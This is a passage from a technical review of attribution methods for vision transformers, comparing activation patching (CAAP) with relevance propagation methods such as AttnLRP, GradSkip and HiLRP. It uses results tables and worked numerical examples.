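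5. Compute the [CLS] token afresh through all the layers. After layer 16, also let the network update the group's tokens.
6. Record the probability of the class as the value of the central patch, and repeat for every other patch.

With *x* for the photograph, *x*₀ for the white image and *S*(*p*) for the group around patch *p*, the vector of patch token *j* at layer *l* is

$$h^l_j = \begin{cases} h^l_j(x) & \text{if } j \in S(p) \\ h^l_j(x_0) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad l = 1, \dots, 16$$

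The blank tokens keep their saved values whatever the group contains, so up to layer 16 only [CLS] responds to the inserted vectors.

One pass per patch would be slow, so Izadi and colleagues run all the patches together, using one [CLS] token for each patch. Each [CLS] token can attend to the photograph's tokens inside its own group and to the white image's tokens everywhere else, but not to the other [CLS] tokens. The white image needs processing only once for all photographs, so each photograph's map takes two passes, one on the photograph and one with the extra [CLS] tokens.

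The paper states that the parallel version gives the same map as the patch-by-patch procedure. As described, the two match until the cut-off. After that, the patch-by-patch procedure updates the group's tokens within the blank image, while the parallel version updates only the [CLS] tokens, so the results could differ somewhat.

Another shortcut stores the white image's contribution to attention in advance, which cuts the arithmetic roughly tenfold. The scores hardly changed. On ViT-L/16, Insertion minus Deletion was 27.67 with the shortcut and 27.50 without it, on a scale of 0 to 100.

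Researchers who work on large language models often use attribution patching, a shortcut that estimates the effect of each replacement from gradients. These estimates can be very inaccurate. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.089 between them and the results of real patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots. CAAP doesn't need this approximation because it performs each replacement.

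### Layers, padding and the blank image

The cut-off at two thirds is a compromise. Izadi and colleagues measured how much an object's patches attend to each other and to the background. Attention within the object rises through the early layers, peaks around the middle, and then falls as attention to the background grows. Copying only the first few layers would transfer little evidence about the class, while copying nearly all of them would transfer tokens that contain information from much of the scene. When they varied the cut-off, intermediate depths gave the best scores, and Deletion was more sensitive to the choice than Insertion.

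Copying a single token instead of a 3 by 3 group gave the worst results of the four shapes tested, probably because a single token gets little attention among so many blank ones. In an invented example, if [CLS] gives each blank token an attention score of 0 and each inserted token a score of 3, one inserted token among 195 blanks gets 9% of the attention, while nine among 187 together get 49%. But grouping blurs the map. If one patch holds all the evidence, every group that contains it scores highly, and the map shows a block 48 pixels wide.

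Average scores were similar whether the blank image was white, black, the dataset's average colour, noise or blurred noise, with modest differences in the Pointing Game. The maps for an individual photograph could still differ depending on which blank image was used.

The contents of the blank image also determine what the test can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching traces only the difference between the two inputs. A white image contains no fish, so a high CAAP value for a goldfish photograph may reflect evidence for "some kind of fish" as well as for goldfish in particular. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a narrower comparison on ViT-B/16, using a picture of a dog and a cat. The replacement image fills each patch with its average colour, and the measured output is the dog logit minus the cat logit. The experiment covers only one picture, and the method learns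 its patch scores instead of measuring them one patch at a time.

### Results, including the retest of ViT-CX

Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with ten other methods on four large networks. ViT-L/16 and DeiT3-L/16 were trained on labelled images, CLIP-L/14 on images with captions, and DINOv2-L/14 on images alone. The table gives Insertion minus Deletion on ImageNet for five of the methods. Libragrad is a gradient method that corrects how gradients flow back through a transformer.

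| Method | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT3-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAAP | 30.75 | 41.52 | 36.98 | 33.28 |
| Libragrad | 19.22 | 30.97 | 14.18 | 35.77 |
| ViT-CX | 22.79 | 19.38 | 28.51 | 20.43 |
| TAM | 19.71 | 27.44 | 22.68 | 31.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.40 | 26.46 | 26.65 | 30.37 |

CAAP's lead on the first three networks is well outside the error margins, which range from 0.8 to 1.7. On DeiT3-L/16 it loses to Libragrad because of its lower Insertion score (64.84 against 69.49). The paper also covers ten smaller or larger versions of these networks. CAAP has the best difference on all of them, though on DeiT3-B/16 it beats Libragrad by only 34.74 to 34.22.

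Most of CAAP's advantage comes from Deletion. On CLIP-L/14, CAAP scores 34.35 on Deletion and Libragrad scores 44.27, while their Insertion scores are nearly equal at 75.88 and 75.24. Although CAAP tests sufficiency and Deletion is closer to a test of necessity, a sufficiency map can do well on Deletion if it gives high values to every region that would be enough for the prediction. Deletion then removes all of those regions early, and the score drops sharply.

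ViT-CX's rank varies mostly by network family. It came second to CAAP on all three sizes of the ordinary ViT, but on every CLIP and DeiT3 network at least two methods besides CAAP beat it.

The results on three further datasets, all with ViT-B/16, are closer:

| Method | Oxford-IIIT Pets | ImageNet-Hard | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAAP | 41.02 | 20.33 | 32.39 |
| RISE | 22.92 | 23.13 | 23.98 |
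| Libragrad | 32.27 | 20.74 | 31.37 |
| ViT-CX | 37.47 | 11.62 | 28.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 16.46 | 11.38 | 10.25 |

RISE ranks first on ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that are difficult to classify, and Libragrad is second, slightly ahead of CAAP. CAAP has the best Deletion score, 10.37, but RISE has a much better Insertion score, 34.82 against CAAP's 30.70. On Food-101, CAAP's lead over Libragrad is about as large as the error margin, and ViT-CX has the best Deletion score.

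In the Pointing Game, CAAP hit the object in 73% of images on ViT-L/16, 74% on CLIP-L/14 and 83% on DeiT3-L/16, well ahead of the other methods. On DINOv2-L/14 it scored only 41%, behind ViT-CX at 45% and Grad-CAM at 44%. The paper reports using 500 images, but these percentages and their error margins fit a sample of 128, in which case ViT-CX's lead over CAAP on DINOv2-L/14 is five images.

ViT-CX also scored slightly higher than CAAP on ViT-B/16, with 67% against 66%. Xie and colleagues had reported 86.4% for ViT-CX on the same design. Izadi and colleagues count a hit only if it falls inside the object's outline, which is stricter than counting hits anywhere in a rectangle around the object.

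Two features of the comparison favour CAAP. The researchers compared its settings on the same images they used to compare it with other methods, so the chosen settings may partly fit that sample. This is less of a concern because the results were stable over a range of cut-offs. The tables also leave out TIS and AtMan. TIS had beaten ViT-CX in two earlier studies.

### How much does patching inside the network add?

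Izadi and colleagues also tried the test with pixels to find out whether internal activations matter. They pasted each 3 by 3 group of patches into a blank image, ran the network normally and used the class score as the central patch's value.

| | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT3-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel insertion: Insertion minus Deletion | 13.88 | 31.47 | 29.62 | 31.17 |
| CAAP: Insertion minus Deletion | 30.75 | 41.52 | 36.98 | 33.28 |
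| Pixel insertion: Pointing Game | 61.7% | 59.4% | 52.3% | 62.5% |
| CAAP: Pointing Game | 73.4% | 74.2% | 41.4% | 82.8% |

The first row comes from subtracting the paper's Deletion scores from its Insertion scores. The paper prints lower differences for pixel insertion (10.63, 14.93, 19.59 and 22.16), which don't match those scores. If the separate scores are right, CAAP's lead is about 10 points rather than 27 on CLIP-L/14, and only 2 on DeiT3-L/16.

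Patching inside the network still gives better faithfulness scores on all four. But pixel insertion alone beats Libragrad, ViT-CX, TAM and Grad-CAM on CLIP-L/14 and DINOv2-L/14. On those two networks, a good part of CAAP's advantage over earlier methods seems to come from testing small groups of patches for sufficiency, whether the test inserts pixels or activations.

On four convolutional networks, a version of CAAP scored only 0.2 to 2.2 points higher on Insertion minus Deletion than removing the same groups of pixels from the photograph. Izadi and colleagues suggest that transformers are more robust to the unusual states that such interventions create.

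### Credit to a location is not credit to its pixels

CAAP tests the sufficiency of a patch's representation, which by layer 16 contains information from elsewhere in the photograph. Heimersheim and Nanda warn more generally that a component copied from a late layer "has seen clean versions of every component" in the layers before it.

In a photograph of a goldfish above gravel, block 5 may add information about the fish to a gravel token. When CAAP copies that token's activation into the blank run, the information reaches [CLS] and raises the goldfish probability, so the map marks the gravel as important. Pasting the gravel's pixels into a blank image would not raise the probability, and covering the gravel in the photograph might not change it either.

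Izadi and colleagues want some of this mixing because, they argue, combining evidence within an object makes its tokens more informative. They stop at two thirds to limit mixing with the background. Their attention measurements support that choice on average but don't rule out leakage through individual tokens. Even mixing within the object makes the map less specific. If the network recognises a bird by its beak and the wing tokens have absorbed that information, CAAP can highlight the wing. Tomczyk and colleagues similarly found with object parts that most of the evidence at a location can survive the removal of its pixels.

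DINOv2-L/14 is the only one of the four models on which pixel insertion beats CAAP in the Pointing Game, by 52% to 41%. Leakage through the abnormally large background tokens that Ma and colleagues investigated may explain this, since a patch pasted into a blank image has no surrounding photograph to absorb information from. With 128 images, though, the gap could partly be chance.

A direct check would be to blank out a patch's pixels in the photograph, run the network again, and copy that patch's new token into the run on the blank image. If the class score stays high, the evidence came from other patches.

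### Network states that no image produces

CAAP combines nine tokens from a photograph with 187 from a white image, and neither group has been affected by the other. No real image would produce this combination. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that it falls outside the network's normal activations, but they see no harm to the network's performance in practice.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how combining parts of normal states can produce an abnormal one. Suppose a network's normal states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs, and the output may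 still look right.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied that second possibility by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the normal test sentences, so Liu and Chen knew exactly which interventions depended on them. The distance from an altered activation to its nearest normal neighbours did not reliably identify these interventions, and on one of the two tasks it did worse than guessing for every model.

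In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of relying on abnormal activity in individual units. The figure was about 30% in one test on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, but that test used an intervention optimised to change the answer. CAAP copies whole vectors and doesn't search for ones that work, so it has less opportunity to exploit such activity. These results all come from language models, so they offer only limited reassurance about vision transformers.

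### Why do CLIP's own patch scores favour the background?

CAAP's maps for CLIP-L/14 favour the object, yet a simpler way of reading the same kind of token usually favours the background. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, applied networks' output heads directly to single patch tokens, as Ghiasi and colleagues had done with ViT-B/16. For each image, they compared the average score of the object's tokens for the correct class with the average score of the background's tokens. These are the percentages of images in which the object scored higher:

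| Network | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet only | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| ViT-B/16, same data, different optimiser | 6.4% | 11.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.1% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 4.3% | 10.6% |

For DINOv2-L/14, whose output head also uses the final patch tokens, the figure at the last layer was 63.5%. A network with reversed maps can still classify accurately. The two versions of ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet had opposite maps but almost the same accuracy on these images, 91.9% and 92.4%.

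The CLIP result looks like a contradiction of CAAP's, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Schaffer and colleagues | CAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of the tokens | second-to-last, also last | first two thirds |
| What reads them | the output head directly | [CLS] through attention, then the output head |
| Surroundings | the photograph | a blank image |
| Unit | one token | up to nine tokens |
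| Score on CLIP | similarity to a caption naming the class | class probability |
| Test | average over object against average over background | match with the object's outline |

Differences in layer probably explain some of the disagreement. In a 12-layer CLIP model, Schaffer and colleagues found no clear preference in the early layers and a growing preference for the background in later ones. CAAP stops copying before the last third of the layers.

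What reads the tokens may matter even more. Schaffer and colleagues prove that a small transformer can produce exactly the same logits with weights that give normal, reversed or nearly flat patch maps. A simplified two-patch version shows how. Let the object's token hold the number 3 and the background's token the number 1. [CLS] multiplies each number by α and adds the results, and the output head divides by α. The class score is (3α + α)/α = 4 for any α except zero. Applying the output head directly to the tokens gives:

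| α | Object | Background | Class score from [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | −3 | −1 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 4 |

With α = −1, the background gets the higher value even though the object contributes three times as much to the class score. CAAP would avoid this error. If blank tokens hold 0, inserting the object's token gives 3α/α = 3 and inserting the background's gives 1. These results don't depend on α because [CLS] reads the tokens in the usual way before the model applies the output head.

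CLIP may work like the α = −1 case. Both results would then be correct, but the direct readout would be a misleading explanation. The toy model proves only that this is possible. Testing it on CLIP would require applying both readouts to the same images at the same layer, which neither paper does.

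## Relevance propagation: dividing the class score backwards through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the class score the network gave the image, normally the logit, and works backwards through the layers to divide it among the patches. It changes neither the image nor the network's activations. If the goldfish logit is 12, LRP might assign 9 to the patches showing the fish, 4 to those showing a water plant and −1 to those showing gravel, which add up to 12.

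Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to explain image classifiers pixel by pixel. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers, but only to identify which attention heads mattered, so it stopped before reaching the input. Propagating relevance back to the patches is harder because attention multiplies activations by each other, and it isn't obvious how to divide a product's relevance between its two factors.

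### Conservation in a linear layer

Suppose a layer computes each output as *y*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub>*a*<sub>j</sub>, and each output already has relevance *R*<sub>i</sub>. The basic rule gives every input a share in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{w_{ij} a_j}{\sum_k w_{ik} a_k} R_i$$

For each output, the fractions add up to 1, so summing over all inputs gives the same total as before, Σ<sub>i</sub> *R*<sub>i</sub>. This property is called conservation. If it holds in every layer, the relevance of the patches adds up to the logit.

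Suppose a fish patch has the value 2 and a gravel patch has the value 1. The first hidden unit computes 3 × fish + 2 × gravel = 8, and the second computes 2 × fish − 2 × gravel = 2. The logit is the first unit plus twice the second, or 8 + 4 = 12, so the units start with relevances of 8 and 4.

| | From the first unit | From the second unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 6/8 × 8 = 6 | 4/2 × 4 = 8 | 14 |
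| Gravel | 2/8 × 8 = 2 | −2/2 × 4 = −4 | −2 |
| Sum | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The gravel has negative relevance because it lowers the class logit. Setting it to zero would raise the logit by exactly 2. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that relevance and the effect of removal agree in this way in any purely linear network.

Real layers also add a constant, the bias, which doesn't come from any patch. If the first unit had a bias of 2, its value and relevance would be 10, and 2 of those 10 would stay with the bias. Bach and colleagues treat biases as extra inputs, so the relevance of the patches and biases together still adds up to the logit, but the relevance of the patches alone no longer does. The usual version of the rule, the ε-rule, also adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

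Another problem is that inputs can partly cancel, as in the second unit, whose relevance of 4 split into 8 and −4. Over many layers, such large opposing shares make a map noisy. The γ-rule reduces the noise by giving positive connections extra weight. It replaces each *w* in the formula with *w* + γ*w*⁺, where *w*⁺ is *w* if positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 0.25, the fish gets 12.67 and the gravel −0.67. The total is still 12, but the gravel's share no longer equals the effect of removing it.

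### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, is a simpler way to trace information through a transformer. It uses only the attention weights. For each block *b*, it averages the attention matrices of all heads and adds the identity matrix *I*, which stands for the residual connection. It then multiplies the results, from the last block back to the first:

$$\hat{A}^{(b)} = I + \text{mean}_h A^{(b)}, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}^{(B)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

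The map comes from the row for [CLS]. Suppose that in block 1 a gravel token divides its attention equally between a fish token and itself, while the fish token and [CLS] attend only to themselves. In block 2, [CLS] gives 0.2 of its attention to the fish and 0.8 to the gravel. Rollout gives the fish 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 and the gravel 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The fish's share is 40%, up from 20% in block 2's attention alone, because the gravel token already contained information from the fish token after block 1.

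The rollout formula doesn't depend on the class, so for a photograph of a dog and a cat, it gives the same map for either class. It also leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs, so its map doesn't show whether the information [CLS] received from a patch raised or lowered the score. Transition attention maps (TAM), a related method that did well in Xie and colleagues' tests, treat the layers as steps in a Markov chain (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026, *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*).

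### Weighting attention by gradients, with and without relevance

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made rollout depend on the class. They run LRP back through the network to get a relevance *R* for every attention weight, and multiply it by the gradient ∇*A* of the class score with respect to that weight. They then set negative products to zero, average over the heads and combine the blocks as in rollout:

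$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \text{mean}_h \left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\right)^+$$

Their second method, from *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), drops LRP and uses the attention weight itself:

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \text{mean}_h \left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot A^{(b)}\right)^+$$

An invented example with one head shows how this separates classes. [CLS] gives 0.6 of its attention to a dog and 0.3 to a cat. For the "cat" score, the gradients are −1 for the dog and 2 for the cat. Multiplying attention by gradient gives −0.6 and 0.6, so only the cat keeps a positive value. For the "dog" score, the gradients are 2 and −1, so the dog gets 1.2 and the cat gets zero.

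The 2020 method had to solve two problems in running LRP through a transformer. First, for a product *y* = *uv*, the standard rule gives each factor the full relevance of *y*, so the total doubles. Second, a residual connection can split a small relevance into large shares of opposite sign. If a token's old value is 101 and the block adds −100, the result is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 101 and −100. The shares still sum to 1, but after a few such layers they become unmanageably large. Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares after each of these operations to keep the total fixed and the parts within bounds.

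They tested both methods on ViT-Base with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They masked 10% to 90% of the pixels in order of relevance and averaged the network's accuracy. Partial LRP uses relevance only to weight the attention heads of the last block.

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and relevance (2020) | 17.03 | 54.16 |
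| Gradient and attention (2021) | 17.32 | 54.61 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Full LRP, older rules | 41.94 | 43.49 |

The two methods score almost the same, and Chefer and colleagues conclude that LRP is unnecessary here. The gradients help moderately. When Chefer and colleagues replaced them with plain attention weights in the 2020 method, the scores worsened to 18.23 and 52.88.

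Neither method divides up the logit. The 2020 method conserves relevance on the way back but then multiplies it by gradients and discards the negative products, so a patch that counts against the class gets a zero, just like a patch that has no effect.

### The AttnLRP rules

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) returned to the original aim of carrying relevance back through every operation to the input. They derived their rules by approximating each operation with a linear function and dividing relevance in proportion to its terms.

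| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Linear map | Divide in proportion to contributions (ε-rule or γ-rule) |
| Non-linear function of a single value, as in the MLP | Pass all relevance through unchanged |
| Product of two activations | Give half to each factor |
| Softmax | Use the formula below, which leaves some relevance behind |
| Layer normalisation | Treat the divisor as a constant and pass relevance through |

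The output of attention is a sum of products, each an attention weight times a value. AttnLRP first divides relevance among the products in proportion to their size, then splits each product's share equally between its weight and its value. If two tokens have weights of 0.5 and values of 6 and 2, the output is 3 + 1 = 4. If the output's relevance is also 4, the first token's weight and value get 1.5 each, and the second token's get 0.5 each. The equal split matches the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over the two orders in which the factors can be added. The product stays zero until both are present, so whichever factor is added second gets full credit, and each averages half.

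The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax. For scores *x* and softmax outputs *s*, the rule is

$$R_{x_i} = x_i \Big(R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_j R_{s_j}\Big)$$

In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If those weights have relevances of 3, 1 and 0, the scores receive relevances of 0.68, 0.02 and 0, so the total falls from 4 to 0.70. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this loss is correct because softmax produces equal weights even when every score is zero. These default weights act like a bias, and they assign the missing relevance to it.

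They don't accept the same argument for layer normalisation. Doubling a vector leaves its normalised version almost unchanged, so a linear approximation at that point would assign over 99% of the relevance to the constant term and hardly any to the input. Treating the divisor as a fixed number avoids this.

That treatment came from *XAI for Transformers* (2022), which identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main causes of unreliable gradient-based explanations. Its method, now usually called CP-LRP, also treats the attention weights as constants, so all relevance flows through the values. A patch therefore receives relevance only for the content it passes on, whereas AttnLRP also gives it relevance for attracting attention.

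Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on ViT-B/16. Like Su and Luo's faithfulness measure, their score is the area between the two removal curves, so higher is better:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| Gradient and attention (2021) | 2.60 |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| Rollout | 1.31 |
| AtMan | 0.70 |

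Switching CP-LRP from the ε-rule to the γ-rule adds 3.53, while the extra rules for attention add only 0.13, so nearly all the improvement on this network comes from suppressing noise in the linear layers. Language models showed no visible noise of this kind. On them, AttnLRP beat CP-LRP with the ε-rule by much more than 0.13, scoring 10.93 to 7.85 in predicting the next word of Wikipedia text. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that accurate maps of vision transformers still depend on choosing γ well.

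### Relevance for positions

Earlier versions of LRP assigned all the relevance of a token entering the first block to the patch's content, although the token also includes a position vector. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, prove that ignoring the position vectors' share breaks conservation, and introduce PA-LRP to account for it. With *E* for the patch's content, *P* for its position vector and *z* = *E* + *P*, each component of the position vector gets

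$$R_P = \frac{P}{P + E + \epsilon} R_z$$

If a token's content contributes 3 and its position contributes 1, PA-LRP splits a relevance of 8 into 6 for content and 2 for position. Some transformers add position information inside every attention layer instead of at the input, and for those PA-LRP calculates a separate share for position at each layer.

To draw the map, Bakish and colleagues add the two kinds of relevance for each patch, keeping only the positive parts, so the map doesn't sum to the logit either. They report that the positional part looks less fragmented and covers more of the object. But it has to be read differently, because blacking out a patch removes its content and leaves its position vector in place, whereas dropping the token removes both. A patch with mostly positional relevance could therefore look important on the map and still make little difference when blacked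 out.

### Gradient-skipping propagation

GradSkip, the method of Buratti and colleagues, addresses two weaknesses of rollout. Rollout counts all heads equally and gives the residual connection the same weight in every block. GradSkip sets both from the image:

1. Run the network forwards and backwards once, saving the patch tokens, their gradients and the attention weights. Rescale the gradients so that every layer's have the same overall size.
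2. Give each patch in the last layer a share of relevance in proportion to the size of its activations times their gradients. The shares add up to 1.
3. Weight each head by the average of two measures: how strongly it attends to tokens with large gradients, and how concentrated its attention is.
4. Estimate what fraction β of the relevance should go through attention, and send the rest straight down the residual connection.
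5. Rescale the result to add up to 1, and repeat for the layer below.

With *W* for the weighted attention matrix, step 4 is

$$R^{(l-1)} = \beta\, W^\top R^{(l)} + (1-\beta) R^{(l)}$$

Suppose the fish token has 0.6 of the relevance and the gravel token has 0.4. The fish token puts 90% of its attention on itself, and the gravel token puts 70% of its attention on the fish. The attention path then gives the fish 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.82. With β = 0.5, averaging this with the fish's previous share of 0.6 gives 0.71.

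GradSkip sets β by comparing the block's output with its input, weighting both by the gradients. When a block changes nothing, Buratti and colleagues want most of its relevance to go through the residual connection. But in such a block the output equals the input, so their formula gives β = 0.5.

The comparison covers GradSkip and ten other methods on 5,000 ImageNet images. The table shows results for ViT-Base, with removed pixels replaced by the average colour. It also gives the number of arithmetic operations per map, in billions. MUTEX builds its masks from the attention matrices.

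| Method | Insertion minus Deletion | Pointing Game | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.868 | 69 |
| MUTEX | 0.43 | 0.861 | 1,003 |
| TIS | 0.42 | 0.823 | 17,809 |
| PA-LRP | 0.32 | 0.614 | 68 |
| RISE | 0.30 | 0.753 | 140,927 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.484 | 67 |
| Gradient and relevance (2020) | 0.29 | 0.768 | 378 |
| ViT-CX | 0.28 | 0.700 | 4,919 |

GradSkip matches the best masking methods with a small fraction of their computation. Its lead over MUTEX and TIS is less certain, because Buratti and colleagues chose its two settings on the ImageNet validation set, which also supplied the test images, and its score is sensitive to those settings. Turning off the filter that ignores heads with weak gradients lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.37.

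Step 5 of GradSkip makes the patch shares sum to 1 whatever the logit, and no share can be negative, so the map ranks the patches but doesn't divide the class score among them. GradSkip also leaves out the [CLS] token, which lets it run on networks that don't have one. Buratti and colleagues accept that leaving it out may lose evidence in a standard vision transformer.

### HiLRP and its four types of operation

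Hierarchical transformers such as Swin contain steps that AttnLRP has no rules for, including merging patches and shifting attention windows. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, avoid writing new rules for every architecture. They break the attention and merging steps of current vision transformers into four types of operation:

- Linear maps, such as the projections that produce queries, keys and values. These use the γ-rule, with γ = 0.25 on most networks.
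- Products of two activations, such as attention weights times values. HiLRP follows CP-LRP, holding the attention weights fixed and sending all relevance through the values.
- Normalisation and gating, including softmax and layer normalisation. HiLRP treats the divisor or gate as a constant.
- Reindexing, which moves numbers around without combining them, as when Swin divides its grid into windows. Each number takes its relevance with it.

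If each step preserves the total relevance, so does any sequence of steps. Patch merging in Swin, for example, reindexes four tokens by placing them end to end, then applies a linear map. If the four tokens contribute 4, 2, 1 and 1 to an output number with a relevance of 16, they receive 8, 4, 2 and 2, and each share returns to the token it came from.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) also works at the level of elementary operations rather than whole architectures. Its method, DynamicLRP, propagates relevance backwards through the graph of operations that software already records to compute gradients.

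In an ablation, holding the attention weights fixed conserved 0.82 of the relevance, while AttnLRP's softmax rule conserved only 0.29. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues conclude that the softmax rule sharpens the picture rather than dividing the logit. Achtibat and colleagues would reply that the missing part belongs to the softmax's built-in default. In either case, most of the logit doesn't appear on the patches under the softmax rule. That rule did locate objects better on ViT-B, so HiLRP gives up some localisation to conserve more of the relevance.

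### Maps that fail to add up can still find the object

To see what happens without rules for the hierarchical steps, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues extended AttnLRP to five hierarchical networks, using ordinary gradients wherever a rule was missing. They then divided the total relevance of all pixels by the logit, so the ideal ratio is 1. The table shows averages over 100 images.

| Network | Extended AttnLRP: total | Extended AttnLRP: Pointing Game | HiLRP: total | HiLRP: Pointing Game |
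|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

The zeros come from normalisation layers that have no propagation rule. Scaling the input of such a layer doesn't change its output, so for any image, the input's values multiplied by their gradients must add up to zero, with positive and negative relevance cancelling exactly.

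A good localisation score does not guarantee that a relevance map divides the class score correctly. A map with values of 5 for the fish, −2 for the plant and −3 for the gravel sums to zero, but it still counts as a hit in the Pointing Game because its peak is on the fish. On Swin-B, the extended AttnLRP map scored slightly higher than HiLRP, although its total was three times too large. HiLRP's code stops with an error if any normalisation layer runs without its rule.

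HiLRP's own totals are far from 1 on most of these networks. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues prove conservation for tokens and confirm it in a high-precision reference version, apart from small losses to biases and stabilising constants. They attribute the gap at the pixels to the γ-rule in the patch embedding and the early convolutional layers. On EfficientViT-B1, the relevance reaching the pixels adds up to only 13% of the logit. The total can also depend on γ, and on EfficientViT-B2 it rises sharply when γ is close to zero.

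Conservation is a weak requirement, because giving each of 196 patches 1/196 of the logit would satisfy it and explain nothing. A second check is needed on where the relevance goes, and Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues used Shapley values for this. They divided each of 50 images into segments, estimated the segments' Shapley values from 64 random orders, and measured the rank correlation between these values and each method's ranking of the segments, where 1 is perfect agreement.

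| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |

HiLRP and Grad-CAM are indistinguishable on the first two networks, given error margins of about 0.06 on each figure. HiLRP is clearly better on EfficientViT-B2, whose attention doesn't use a softmax. Shapley values come from hiding and revealing parts of the image, so the comparison with them is also the paper's most direct evidence that relevance reflects the effects of interventions, though a correlation of about 0.5 means it does so only partly.

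### Relevance and the effect of removing a patch

In a linear network, removing a patch that was assigned 3 of a logit of 12 would lower the logit to 9. In a transformer, the 3 is the patch's share of the existing score under a particular set of rules, and removing the patch can have a larger effect, a smaller one or none. For example, if an image shows two goldfish and either is enough to produce the full logit, LRP still divides the score between them, although removing just one leaves the logit unchanged.

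Multiplication is one cause of the difference. You et al. use the function *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4, which gives 24. Setting any one input to zero removes all 24, so the three effects add up to 72, and no division of 24 can match them. The shares also depend on the order of multiplication, even though the order doesn't change the function or its outputs. If the network multiplies the first two inputs first, the half-and-half rule gives shares of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the rule gives 12, 6 and 6.

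You and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. They built two small attention networks without softmax that computed the same function in different orders, and their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79. Softmax introduces a similar ambiguity. Adding 1 to every score in the earlier example leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the shares from 0.68, 0.02 and 0 to 1.02, 0.04 and −0.36.

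Holding attention fixed causes a different mismatch. Dropping a token raises the attention weights on the remaining tokens, and any rule that treats the weights as constants omits this increase.

To measure how closely relevance follows removal in practice, You and colleagues used BERT, a text transformer, masking one token at a time and recording the change in the logit. These are the average correlations on two sets of reviews:

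| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Fixed attention does better on SST, but its advantage nearly disappears on IMDB, which has longer texts. The results may not carry over to images, but they show that the connection can be weak even for the best of these methods.

Removing one token at a time is also an imperfect reference, because it misses redundant evidence. You et al. also removed tokens cumulatively in order of importance, and scored each ranking by the gap between removing the least important tokens first and removing the most important first. On IMDB, the ranking from single removals scored 3.14, while CP-LRP scored 6.75 and AttnLRP 6.36. A relevance map can therefore disagree with single removals and still be a better guide to which tokens matter together.

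### The case for relevance propagation

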